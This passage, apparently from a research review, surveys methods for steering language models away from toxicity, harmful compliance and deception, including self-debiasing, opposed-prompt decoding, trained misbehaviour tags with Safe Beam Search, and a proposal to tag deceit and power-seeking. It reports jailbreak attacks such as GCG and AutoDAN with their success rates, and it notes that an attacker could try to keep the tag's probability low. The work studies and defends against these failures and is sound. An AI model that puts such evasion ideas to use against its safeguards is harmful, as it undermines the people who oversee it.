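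Larger models recognised the attributes better. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, was no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and Google's largest T5 model, with 11 billion, reached 87.3%. The texts came from the two extremes of the scale, so borderline cases would presumably be harder. But Perspective API makes mistakes, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been correct answers.

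Small changes in wording sometimes affected accuracy. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered it sharply for almost every model. The smaller models did no better than chance when the question mentioned only "toxic language" without explaining what that meant.

### Self-debiasing

For self-debiasing, Schick and colleagues put a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front of the text and compared the resulting prediction with the ordinary one. Where the description $d$ makes a token more likely, the decoder scales its probability down. It leaves all other tokens alone, apart from the final rescaling. In symbols, with $\Delta$ as the difference between the two probabilities,

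$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid x,d)$$

$$\hat p(w \mid x) \;\propto\; s(\Delta)\,p(w \mid x), \qquad s(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta} & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

The constant λ sets the strength. The researchers considered a simpler rule that bans every token with a negative difference, but a ban would make perplexity infinite whenever a banned token was the correct one. For the same reason, they never let $s$ fall below 0.01.

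Unlike subtraction, this rule depends on the difference between two probabilities rather than their ratio. In the earlier four-token example, the unwanted token B had a probability of 30% ordinarily and 70% in the bad mode. At λ = 10, self-debiasing multiplies B's probability by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, and B ends up at 0.8%. The improbable token D, which rose to 36% under subtraction, stays at about 0.1%, so self-debiasing doesn't need a plausibility cut-off.

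But self-debiasing barely affects rare words at moderate strengths. Suppose the description raises the probability of an insult from 0.1% to 2%. Subtraction at α = 1 would divide the insult's probability by 20. Self-debiasing uses the difference between the two probabilities, which is only 0.019, so it lowers the insult's probability by 17% at λ = 10 and by 85% at λ = 100.

A developer can target several attributes at once by giving the model a separate description of each and using the most negative difference for each token. Schick and colleagues did this for all six attributes with GPT-2 XL. They prompted it with 1,225 openings that tend to make many language models produce toxic text, and counted an attribute as present when Perspective API gave it a probability of at least 50%. The table shows the average over the six attributes.

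| Method | Continuations with an unwanted attribute | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unchanged | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Keywords instead of descriptions, λ = 100 | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| List of 403 banned words | 27.2% | not measured |
| GPT-2 XL trained further on clean web text | 32.8% | 18.8 |

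These perplexities measure how well the model predicted existing Wikipedia articles, so they are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who measured the text their models wrote. The rise from 17.5 to 21.4 therefore means the decoder had started to penalise some words that harmless articles contain.

Human readers did not notice any harm to the writing. Three annotators assessed each continuation of 100 of the openings, with and without self-debiasing at λ = 100. With self-debiasing, the average share with an unwanted attribute fell from 25.2% to 12.7%. The annotators rated 87.0% of the continuations fluent with self-debiasing and 83.3% without it, and coherence also rose slightly. They found the attributes much less often than Perspective API did, but both rates fell by about half.

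The method failed on some openings. One was a police report that broke off partway through a quoted death threat. With self-debiasing at λ = 10, GPT-2 XL completed the threat exactly as before. The opening had probably made a threat so likely that the description could hardly raise its probability, and the decoder therefore did not reduce it.

A replication suggests that the method also depends on how closely a behaviour is tied to particular words. *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* (Kumar, Ma and Zeligson, 2023) reports an average fall of about 50% for the six original attributes, but only 27% for insults and 21% for political bias, which were new. GPT-2 XL recognised insults more accurately than any other attribute, so poor recognition does not explain the smaller fall for insults. Self-debiasing made the typical words rarer, including "Trump" in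 political text, but a sentence can remain insulting or one-sided without them.

### Why not simply ask for better text?

A developer could put "The following text is not racist:" in front of the text and skip the comparison. Schick and colleagues decided against this partly because language models of the time often misunderstood negation, and partly because a single request would have made it harder to target several attributes at once.

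Their main reason was that people rarely say a text isn't racist unless someone might think it is. After such a statement, a sentence like "the sun is shining" becomes less likely, because the model has learned that something connected with racism is more likely to follow. Putting the statement in a prompt therefore changes the probability of nearly every word. Self-debiasing adjusts only the words that the description makes more likely, and leaves the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged.

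The argument applies most clearly to models like GPT-2, which only continue text. Developers now train chat models to follow instructions, so asking them to be safe is more likely to work. Steering away from a bad prompt must therefore work better than using a good prompt alone to justify the extra computation.

### From descriptions to opposed prompts

Two later methods combine a good prompt with a bad one. ROSE (Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a "reverse prompt" designed to draw out the unwanted behaviour, and penalises the tokens that this prompt favours. *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several kinds of behaviour.

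They began with a failure of good prompts. They gave chat models false information and asked them to answer from it, which tests whether a model follows the supplied text instead of its memory. Llama 2, for example, read that the official language of France is English and then had to name the official language of a Frenchman's country. The good prompt raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6. "French" was still about half a point ahead, so the model gave the wrong answer for the task. Comparison with a bad prompt that told the model to rely on its own knowledge could close such a gap.

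PromptCD scores each token by its log-probability under the good prompt, $p_{+}$, minus γ times its log-probability under the bad prompt, $p_{-}$. The score is equivalent to negative guidance with an extra factor:

$$\log p_{+} - \gamma \log p_{-} = (1-\gamma)\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{+} - \alpha \log p_{-}\big], \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Bi and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which corresponds to a guidance strength α of 1. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ has the same effect as a temperature of 2. It makes no difference if the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, but it makes sampled text more random. (This γ is unrelated to the γ of classifier-free guidance above, where 1 means no guidance.)

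The decoder also applies Li and colleagues' plausibility cut-off to the prediction under the good prompt, and here the cut-off was essential. As a rough check that the model was still answering the question, Bi and colleagues measured how often an answer contained either the fact in the supplied text or the one the model remembered. With the cut-off, the rate stayed within about two percentage points of the ordinary rate on four chat models. Without it, the rate fell from 78.9% to 30.7% on Llama 2 and from 88.8% to 62.4% on Qwen2.5. This is a clearer test of the cut-off than the one by Mu and colleagues.

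The safety results look strong. SafeEdit is a set of harmful requests wrapped in prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The share of responses to it that an automatic classifier judged safe rose from 40.6% to 96.7% for Llama 2, from 12.2% to 95.3% for Llama 3, from 17.6% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5 and from 9.9% to 38.7% for Mistral. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fluency scores fell for three of them, most clearly for Qwen2.5, from 8.0 to 6.4.

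It's unclear how much of this comes from the bad prompt, because Bi and colleagues did not report safety results for the good prompt alone. They did compare PromptCD with ordinary prompts in their experiments on following supplied text. On one of those datasets, Llama 2 gave the answer in the supplied text 43.4% of the time without help, 74.6% with the better of two ordinary prompts and 76.0% with PromptCD. Most of that gain came from ordinary prompting, although PromptCD also cut the share of answers from memory from 15.4% to 6.4%. On Mistral, PromptCD added more, raising the rate from 73.4% to 86.2%. On Llama 3, one of the ordinary prompts did slightly better than PromptCD.

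Bi and colleagues also tested honesty, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 3 chose the true answer 49.2% of the time with PromptCD and 32.0% without it. This is only weak evidence about deception, because TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular errors rather than whether it says something it represents as false. PromptCD took about 1.7 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

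### An independent comparison

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 27 methods that change a model's behaviour without further training. Five use contrastive decoding, three to make answers more truthful and two to make them safer. One of the three truthfulness methods, Induce-then-Contrast, builds on the idea of an anti-expert. It creates a version of the model that tends to invent facts, then penalises the tokens that version is likely to produce.

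The researchers tested several of the 27 methods, including ROSE, on the same models and tasks. They also tested Llama 2's standard safety prompt, which gives a rough idea of how well simply asking for safe behaviour works. GCG and AutoDAN, the attacks in the table below, add computer-generated text to a harmful request to prevent a refusal. The researchers did not run these attacks on the largest model. All figures are percentages.

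| Measure | Model | No method | Safety prompt | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | Mistral 7B | 67.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 98.5 | 100 | 99.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 97.5 | 83.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 97.5 | 70.0 |
| GCG attacks that succeeded | Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 39.5 | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0 | 5.5 | 14.0 |
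| AutoDAN attacks that succeeded | Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 61.0 | 25.5 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 | 52.5 | 21.5 |

On plain harmful requests, the safety prompt beat ROSE on every model. ROSE made both Llama 3.1 models refuse less often than they did with neither method. Against AutoDAN, ROSE was much better than the safety prompt on Mistral and Llama 3.1, though it was slightly worse against GCG. Steering away from a bad prompt therefore seems most useful against some attacks that a good prompt fails to stop.

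Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe responses are especially hard to draw out of Llama 3.1. If a bad prompt had no effect, the comparison would have nothing to remove, but that would not explain a fall in refusals. One possible explanation is that the bad prompt makes the model more cautious. Suppose the model starts its answer with a refusal 60% of the time under the good prompt, and 90% of the time under the reverse prompt because it is an obvious attempt at misuse. Negative guidance at α = 1 then treats refusing as the unwanted behaviour and lowers its probability to 20%. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation.

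Part of the fall may come from how they counted refusals. They searched for set phrases, so a refusal in unusual words would count as compliance, and ROSE might well change the wording. The same problem would also make ROSE look worse against attacks, but its results there were good.

ROSE also changed behaviours it was not aimed at. The share of correct answers on TruthfulQA rose on all four models, from 41.1% to 53.1% on the largest. Accuracy on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, fell on all four, from 94.8% to 86.7% on the largest. On Llama 2, answers took 19.3 seconds instead of 8.6, partly because the decoder had to process two extra prompts.

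DoLa needs no bad prompt because it contrasts the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers. It had little effect on safety in most cases, though one version raised refusals on the largest Llama model from 88.0% to 92.5%.

The newest model in the study, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. Later models may understand a bad prompt better, but their developers have also had more time to train them to resist it. The results for Llama 3.1 therefore do not settle how well ROSE would work on the leading models of 2026.

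### What a trained tag could add

A description of bad behaviour works only if the model responds by predicting that behaviour. Refusal training teaches a chat model to refuse instead, and ROSE's results on Llama 3.1 may reflect that conflict. A misbehaviour tag is not an instruction the model can decline, so it could still make the model predict the bad behaviour when a description would make it refuse. But the tag would have to remain associated with bad text after later safety training.

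Tags can also teach a behaviour that the model does not recognise from a description. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance when Schick and colleagues asked it to identify toxic text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size on labelled comments, and it was an effective anti-expert in the pair that reduced toxic outputs to 11.8%. Larger models need less help with familiar categories such as profanity. Labelled examples should still be useful for behaviours that are hard to describe, or that a developer defines differently from most people.

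Schick and colleagues got better results from full descriptions than from keywords, even when they applied the keywords at twice the strength. With a tag, the developer doesn't have to find the right wording, because the tag gets its meaning from the examples that carry it. The difficulty is then in the labels, which can be as imprecise as Korbak and colleagues' bad token.

A tag could also isolate the misbehaviour better than a separate anti-expert does. The toxic GPT-2 had learned the style of online comments along with their toxicity, and subtracting it without a matching expert damaged the text. If a developer tags sentences within ordinary documents, the tagged and untagged text come from the same sources and share much of their style, so the difference between them is mainly the behaviour. This advantage disappears if nearly all the tagged text comes from one kind of website.

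Training a model with tags does not ensure that the tags work well in every domain. Liu and colleagues tested CTRL, the 2019 model with control codes, by giving it the code for reviews and a five-star rating. On openings that GPT-2 continued positively about half the time, CTRL wrote positive text 62% of the time. Their own expert and anti-expert, which had also learned from reviews, reached 94%. They thought CTRL did worse because its codes worked only in the domain where the model had learned them. But they used the codes to steer towards a style and did not subtract one prediction from another, so the gap does not show how well a trained tag would work for negative guidance.

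Descriptions are much easier to change than trained tags. A developer who discovers a new kind of misbehaviour can write a sentence about it and test the result the same day, whereas a tag requires labelled examples and more training. The extra training need not be extensive if a few hundred examples are enough, as they were for the toxic anti-expert. None of these studies compared a trained tag with a good description in the same model, so it is unknown whether the tag's advantages would justify the extra work.

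## What has been tested with tags trained into the model itself?

Maini and colleagues trained a misbehaviour tag into SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model about 14 times the size of those Korbak and colleagues used. They measured how often SafeLM complied with harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malware, but not whether the model itself deceives anyone.

The tag was one of several changes to the training text, so any benefit from it has to be separated from the benefit of the others. Maini and colleagues first scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. They had another model rewrite harmful passages to explain the danger, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They then turned those conversations into moral lessons written like ordinary web pages.

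### A tag scattered through harmful text

Korbak and colleagues put a token in front of each sentence. Maini and colleagues instead insert the tag before each word of an unsafe passage with 5% probability, so a 200-word passage contains about ten tags at random places. Safe text never contains the tag.

This gives the model's prediction of the tag a simple meaning. Let $x$ be the text so far and $b$ the condition that it belongs to an unsafe passage. If the model has learned the pattern well, and no tag has appeared yet, then

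$$p(\text{tag} \mid x) = 0.05 \times p(b \mid x)$$

The tag's probability can't rise much above 5%, even when the model's estimated probability that the text is harmful is 100%. A tag probability of 4% corresponds to an estimate of 80%, and the 1% threshold that Xhonneux and colleagues used for one of their models would correspond to 20% here.

Random placement lets a decoder check for danger after any word, rather than only between sentences, as with a tag that appears only at the start of a sentence. But random placement also makes the simpler remedy, banning the tag, almost useless. Unsafe training text has no tag at 95% of its positions, so the absence of a tag at one position is only weak evidence that the text is safe. If the model's estimate that a passage is unsafe is 80% and the decoder blocks the tag at the next position, the estimate should fall only to about 79%.

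Maini and colleagues also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils). They suggest that 5% provides enough tags to learn from without providing too many.

The researchers made the labels deliberately broad. They scored each text with two classifiers and kept the higher score, because they would rather mislabel safe text than miss unsafe text. Small language models labelled text poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested but didn't use for the final scores, gave 4 out of 5 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". The classifiers they did use also marked some harmless text as unsafe, so this tag, like Korbak and colleagues' bad token, covers more than its name suggests.

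### Safe Beam Search

To use the tag during generation, Maini and colleagues modified beam search, a decoding method that develops several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. Their version, Safe Beam Search, repeats four steps:

1. Extend each partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, run the model once more and read the probability that the tag comes next.
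3. Discard the half of the extended answers with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, keep a fixed number with the highest overall probability.

When the text is long enough, the decoder outputs the most probable surviving answer.

Suppose the tag marks deception and the gearbox seller's message has two partial versions, "The gearbox is" with probability 0.6 and "The gearbox has" with probability 0.4. The decoder tries three continuations of each and keeps two.

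| Extended message | Overall probability | Tag probability | Ordinary beam search | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gearbox is perfect | 0.30 | 4.0% | kept | discarded in step 3 |
| The gearbox has never | 0.16 | 3.0% | kept | discarded in step 3 |
| The gearbox has a | 0.14 | 1.0% | dropped | kept |
| The gearbox is faulty | 0.12 | 0.3% | dropped | kept |
| The gearbox is old | 0.06 | 0.8% | dropped | dropped in step 4 |
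| The gearbox has been | 0.04 | 1.5% | dropped | discarded in step 3 |

The search looks only one token ahead, so it can react to a claim only as the words appear. For example, "The gearbox has a" could still become "The gearbox has a flawless record".

The rule in step 3 compares candidates only with each other, so half of them survive even if all are harmful. If all are harmless, the decoder still discards half, based on differences that may be little more than noise. The search also depends on step 1 to supply an acceptable continuation, because it can only choose from what the model proposed.

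Safe Beam Search avoids a predicted tag. It does not subtract the labelled mode, because the decoder never puts the tag in the text and never computes what the model would write after it. The two methods are nevertheless related. If the model's predictions were perfectly consistent, the 5% rule would let a decoder work out the ratio used in subtraction from the tag's probability:

$$\frac{p(w \mid x,b)}{p(w \mid x)} = \frac{p(\text{tag} \mid x,w)}{p(\text{tag} \mid x)}$$

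The numerator on the right is the number Safe Beam Search uses for each candidate $w$, so in the ideal case both methods use the same information about each token. Subtraction lowers a token's probability in proportion to a power of the ratio, while the search only ranks the candidates and removes every one above the midpoint, no matter how far above.

The search also takes more computation than subtraction, which needs only one extra prediction per step. The search needs one for every candidate, so with ten partial answers and five continuations of each, it would need 50 per step.

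A real model may not be consistent. It could predict the tag well but write poor continuations after it. The success of Safe Beam Search is therefore encouraging for subtraction, but subtraction itself still needs to be tested.

### What the tag and the search achieved

Maini and colleagues tested their models at three stages. Straight after pretraining, they gave the models the openings of harmful texts to complete. They tested again after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant and here included examples of refusal. The third test came after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because training on harmless material like this is known to weaken a model's refusals. Both later tests used four standard collections of harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

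| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | Safety pretraining, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

Maini and colleagues report that the standard model completed 44% of the harmful openings, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model using the search. With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained model completed 28.8%.

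The effect of the search is harder to separate from that of the tagged training. The 23.0% in the middle column also appears in the chart for a separate test of the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral lessons, which did not involve the tag (the discussion of that test gives 20.0%). The middle column therefore probably describes a model without tags. In that case, the other training material reduced attack success after the mathematics training by 15.8 points, and the tag and the search together reduced it by another 14.7. No column shows a tagged model with ordinary decoding, so the contribution of tagged training alone is unknown. If the model in the middle column did have tags, the search alone would account for the 14.7-point reduction.

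In the separate test of what each kind of material added, rewritten harmful text lowered the rate from 38.8% to 33.6%, refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and moral lessons lowered it to 23.0%. Training on only the safest text had raised the rate slightly.

Instruction tuning made all the models look safe, but the mathematics training then undid much of that. Maini and colleagues call the increase in harmful output marginal for their own models, but with ordinary decoding it rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. With the search, it was 8.3% after the mathematics training. One possible reason is that the search needs only the ranking of the candidates. Mathematics problems contain no harmfulness tags, so training on them may well have lowered the tag's probability everywhere. That would not affect a rule that always discards the worst half of the candidates, but a warning with a fixed threshold could stop working.

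Maini and colleagues report no loss of performance on general tasks. Their published scores average 42.8% for the standard model and 42.9% for the one trained with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, with no separate result for tagged training or for Safe Beam Search. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, though both figures are too low to mean much. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the safety-pretrained model was more helpful than the standard one, but that test also left out Safe Beam Search, the part most likely to interfere with harmless answers.

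### When the model learns the tag

To add a tag during pretraining, a developer has to label the text and train a model from the start. It takes less work to teach an existing model the tag during instruction tuning, much as Xhonneux and colleagues did with their red flag token. Maini and colleagues compared the two approaches after fine-tuning on mathematics. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the tag was in pretraining and about 30% of the time when it was only in instruction tuning.

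They conclude that a tag learned late is brittle, but their comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of early tagging. The late-tagged model had standard pretraining, so it had also missed the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral lessons. A fairer measure is how much the tag improved on each model's own starting point. The late tag cut attack success by about a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%. The early tag, together with the search, cut it by nearly two thirds, from 23.0% to 8.3%. Early tagging still looks better, provided the late-tagged model also used the search.

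Maini and colleagues also added a small share of tagged completions to the early-tagged model's instruction-tuning data so that it would keep the association. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model would keep an association learned in pretraining if instruction tuning never used the tag.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked at timing more closely in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. Some of them had also worked on the earlier paper, and they used the same size of model. They trained three models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, then introduced the tags and the other safety material. They trained a fourth model only on safe text throughout.

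The best time to start using tags depended on the decoder. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were generally the safest. With Safe Beam Search, using ten partial answers, the model that had tags from the beginning was the safest after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after fine-tuning on mathematics. Sam and colleagues suggest that the model predicts the tag's probability more reliably when the tag has been paired with harmful text for longer, which matters only for a decoder that uses that probability.

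They found some support for this by training a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell safe from unsafe text using the activity of the model's final layer. The probe did best on models that had seen the tags from the start, and starting early made much less difference without tags. Because the probe does not involve the search, this result is the clearest sign that tagged training changes the model itself, though it does not show that the model behaves better under ordinary decoding.

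Attacks with optimised text gave the opposite result on timing. Sam and colleagues used GCG, one of the attacks in Si and colleagues' comparison, to optimise text against each model. Under Safe Beam Search, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks significantly better than the one that started at 0%. With ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference. No single starting point was therefore best against both plain requests and optimised attacks, and the researchers offer no specific explanation for the difference. GCG optimised the text only for compliance. An attacker who knew about the search could also try to keep the tag's probability low, which would be a harder test.

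The timing results also do not separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts later sees fewer tags and less safety material. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing matters as well.

Sam and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests. Under Safe Beam Search, models that had started early refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their remaining answers were helpful. Some failures happened because generation stopped when the model wrote the tag, which would have left the user with a broken answer. Sam and colleagues suggest that a developer could replace such answers with a standard refusal.

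### Steering with the source of a text

A label can identify a document's source rather than describe behaviour. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document, mainly to make training more efficient. Their method, MeCo, uses these labels for the first 90% of training and plain documents for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way reached the same average score as a standard model trained on 50% more text.

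The addresses also reduced toxic language. When the prompt began with en.wikipedia.org, the model trained with MeCo had an average toxicity score, measured by Korbak and colleagues' procedure, several times lower than that of a standard model given no address. The address also lowered toxicity in a standard model trained without such labels, but the effect was stronger with MeCo.

This steers the model towards a good source, much like starting from Korbak and colleagues' good token. It needs no toxicity classifier, because web text usually comes with its address. But an address is a crude label for behaviour, since Wikipedia differs from other sites in subject, tone and format as well as in toxicity. A chat model steered this way might become more like an encyclopaedia in all of these ways.

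MeCo also cannot be used to warn of misbehaviour. Gao and colleagues excluded the web address from the training objective because predicting it slightly reduced performance on other tasks. The model therefore learned to use the address as context but not to predict it, so a decoder has no probability to monitor. Safety Pretraining trained its model both to use its tag as context and to predict it, but used only the prediction.

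Two of their findings are relevant to subtraction. First, they confirm that a model needs practice without labels. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on labelled documents and then tested it without an address, its accuracy on one set of science questions was 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for a standard model. Ending the training with plain documents fixes this. Second, giving the model the address of a bad source also changes its behaviour. With the address of 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts, the model answered 53.6% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 54.7% with no address. Gao and colleagues used addresses only to condition the model, but a decoder could use the 4chan prediction as the one to avoid. The small drop from 54.7% suggests that the contrast would be weak, at least on this task.

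### A proposal for deceit and power-seeking

Harmful requests and toxic comments are relatively easy to label. In 2023, in the forum post that suggested the warning light, Dearnaley proposed extending Korbak and colleagues' method to the behaviours that worry alignment researchers most. The post does not include an experiment.

Dearnaley proposes having a classifier go through the whole pretraining set and put opening and closing tags around passages of certain kinds. Deceit, power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy would each have their own tag, as would things that are acceptable in some settings, such as sexual content or anger. A strong language model could do the labelling at first, and the developer could then train a cheaper model to imitate it.

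During generation, the decoder would ban the opening tag for deceit. For behaviour that is only sometimes unwanted, it could lower the tag's logit instead, so the model would rarely produce anger unprompted but could still write an angry character when the story clearly called for one. Banning makes more sense here than with Maini and colleagues' scattered tags, because if every deceptive passage in training begins with a tag, the model can treat a missing tag as evidence that what follows is honest.

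The central argument is that labelling deception is easier than catching a clever AI system in a lie, because the classifier only has to recognise deception by people who wrote before it existed and had no reason to evade it. If the model learns the same distinction, the developer can use it without outwitting the model. Dearnaley limits the claim to deceit that the model learned from human text or recognises as similar, and expects the method to work up to roughly human-level systems.

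Commenters on the post objected that a model unable to write bad things would also be unable to warn about them. Dearnaley would tag only the act itself. If Alice truthfully says that Bob is lying, her sentence gets no deceit tag, so a model barred from producing deceit-tagged text could still write it. The classifier would then have to tell a lie from a report of one, which is harder than scoring toxic language. Another commenter asked why this would be better than checking the model's output for deceit and training against it. Dearnaley gave reasons for optimism but acknowledged that someone would have to try it, and that labelling a full pretraining set and training on it would be expensive.

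Safety Pretraining has since tested part of the idea, showing that a model can learn to predict a tag for harmful text well enough to help a decoder avoid such text. There is no comparable result here for deceit or power-seeking, where the labels themselves may be wrong. For example, a seller who says "The gearbox is perfect" may be lying or telling the truth, and a classifier given only that sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

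### The missing test of subtraction

None of these experiments subtracts the labelled mode. A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no test of this subtraction using a tag trained into the model to mark AI misbehaviour. GeDi, an older method, comes close, but the large model it steered had no labelled mode of its own.

Two recent papers each contain part of such a test. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu and colleagues subtracted an unwanted prediction from another prediction, but they produced the unwanted one with a written prompt rather than a trained tag. *MOSAIC* (2026) trains control tokens into the model, but these tokens switch on refusals, which the developer wants.

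The training method in *MOSAIC* could still be useful for subtraction. Its designers worried that a model would learn to refuse everything whenever a control token was present, so they train the tokens to keep the model's predictions on harmless requests close to those it makes without them. A developer could train a misbehaviour tag the same way, so that it changed the model's predictions only where misbehaviour was possible. On harmless text, the predictions with and without the tag would then be nearly equal, and subtracting one from the other would change almost nothing.

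SafeLM would suit the missing experiment. Its tag appears at random points within text, so a decoder could insert it just before the token being predicted and reuse the rest of the computation, as Yang and colleagues did with "OUTPUT ERROR". A researcher could then compare ordinary decoding, Safe Beam Search and subtraction at several guidance strengths on the same requests. The result would depend on how the model responds to the tag after refusal training. If it continued with a refusal, subtraction could backfire, as ROSE may have done on Llama 3.1.

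## Does steering away work better when the model knows the bad behaviour well?

Keeping a labelled mode makes sense only if a decoder can steer a model away from a behaviour more effectively when the model has learned that behaviour well. Otherwise a developer could delete the bad text and lose nothing. The assumption holds in the extreme case. A model that has never learned how deceptive sellers write would make the same prediction with a deception tag as without it, so the ratio of the two predictions would be 1 for every token and subtraction would change nothing. It takes experiments to find out how much the model must learn about a behaviour, and whether the text that teaches it does more harm than steering can undo.

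### Adding 4chan to clean text

The most direct test concerned toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the group that proposed contrastive decoding) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean training text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They added 4chan posts in shares from 0% to 25%, in steps of 5 percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds and put no tags in the 4chan text.

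Their main steering method was inference-time intervention, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. It acts on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, the researchers looked for a direction in its activity that separates toxic from harmless text. They then shifted the activity of the best 30 heads away from toxicity at every step, with a weak, medium or strong push. This isn't strictly negative guidance, because the model makes only one prediction per token, but both methods depend on the model having an internal distinction between toxic and harmless text. The researchers also tried a simpler method, a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased output.

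They used 3,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from Toxigen, a collection of harmless and toxic statements, with the toxic ones targeting 13 demographic groups. Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The last column below shows how well each model still predicted ordinary web text, given as perplexity converted from the published losses.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
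|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

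Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but with the prompt or any strength of intervention it was less toxic. On Toxigen, unsteered toxicity rose with the share of 4chan data up to 20%, while steered toxicity fell until the share reached 10%. Steered toxicity then rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favours the 4chan model unfairly, because strong steering nearly doubled its perplexity but raised the clean model's by only about a third. It is fairer to compare settings with similar perplexity, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (17.3) and strong steering of the clean one (17.8). At those settings, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8), but its advantage disappeared on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). At weaker settings,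 the 4chan model kept a small advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 20.1 at a perplexity of 14.2, while the clean model scored 20.4 at a perplexity of 15.2.

The gain may be larger on Toxigen because the 4chan posts came from a board notorious for insulting the kinds of groups Toxigen covers. The probes Li and colleagues describe were also trained on Toxigen texts, so the steering may work best on that kind of toxicity.

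Exposure also helped DPO, which changes the model permanently. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on Toxigen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 10% model scored 27.5 and 13.0, with almost the same perplexity. Exposure helped ordinary fine-tuning on good examples much less, by about 2 points on each test. DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, so it may benefit more from a model that can already tell them apart.

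The results against hostile prompts are less certain. The GCG attack, run on 200 harmful prompts, succeeded about 80% of the time on both models without steering. Strong steering reduced the success rate to 46% on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model, but the difference between the models is small enough to be chance with 200 prompts.

### Why exposure could make toxicity easier to separate

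Li and colleagues explain their results through superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in has to let concepts share directions. If toxicity shares a direction with something harmless, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from the harmless thing. They measure how far concept $i$ is entangled with others by

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

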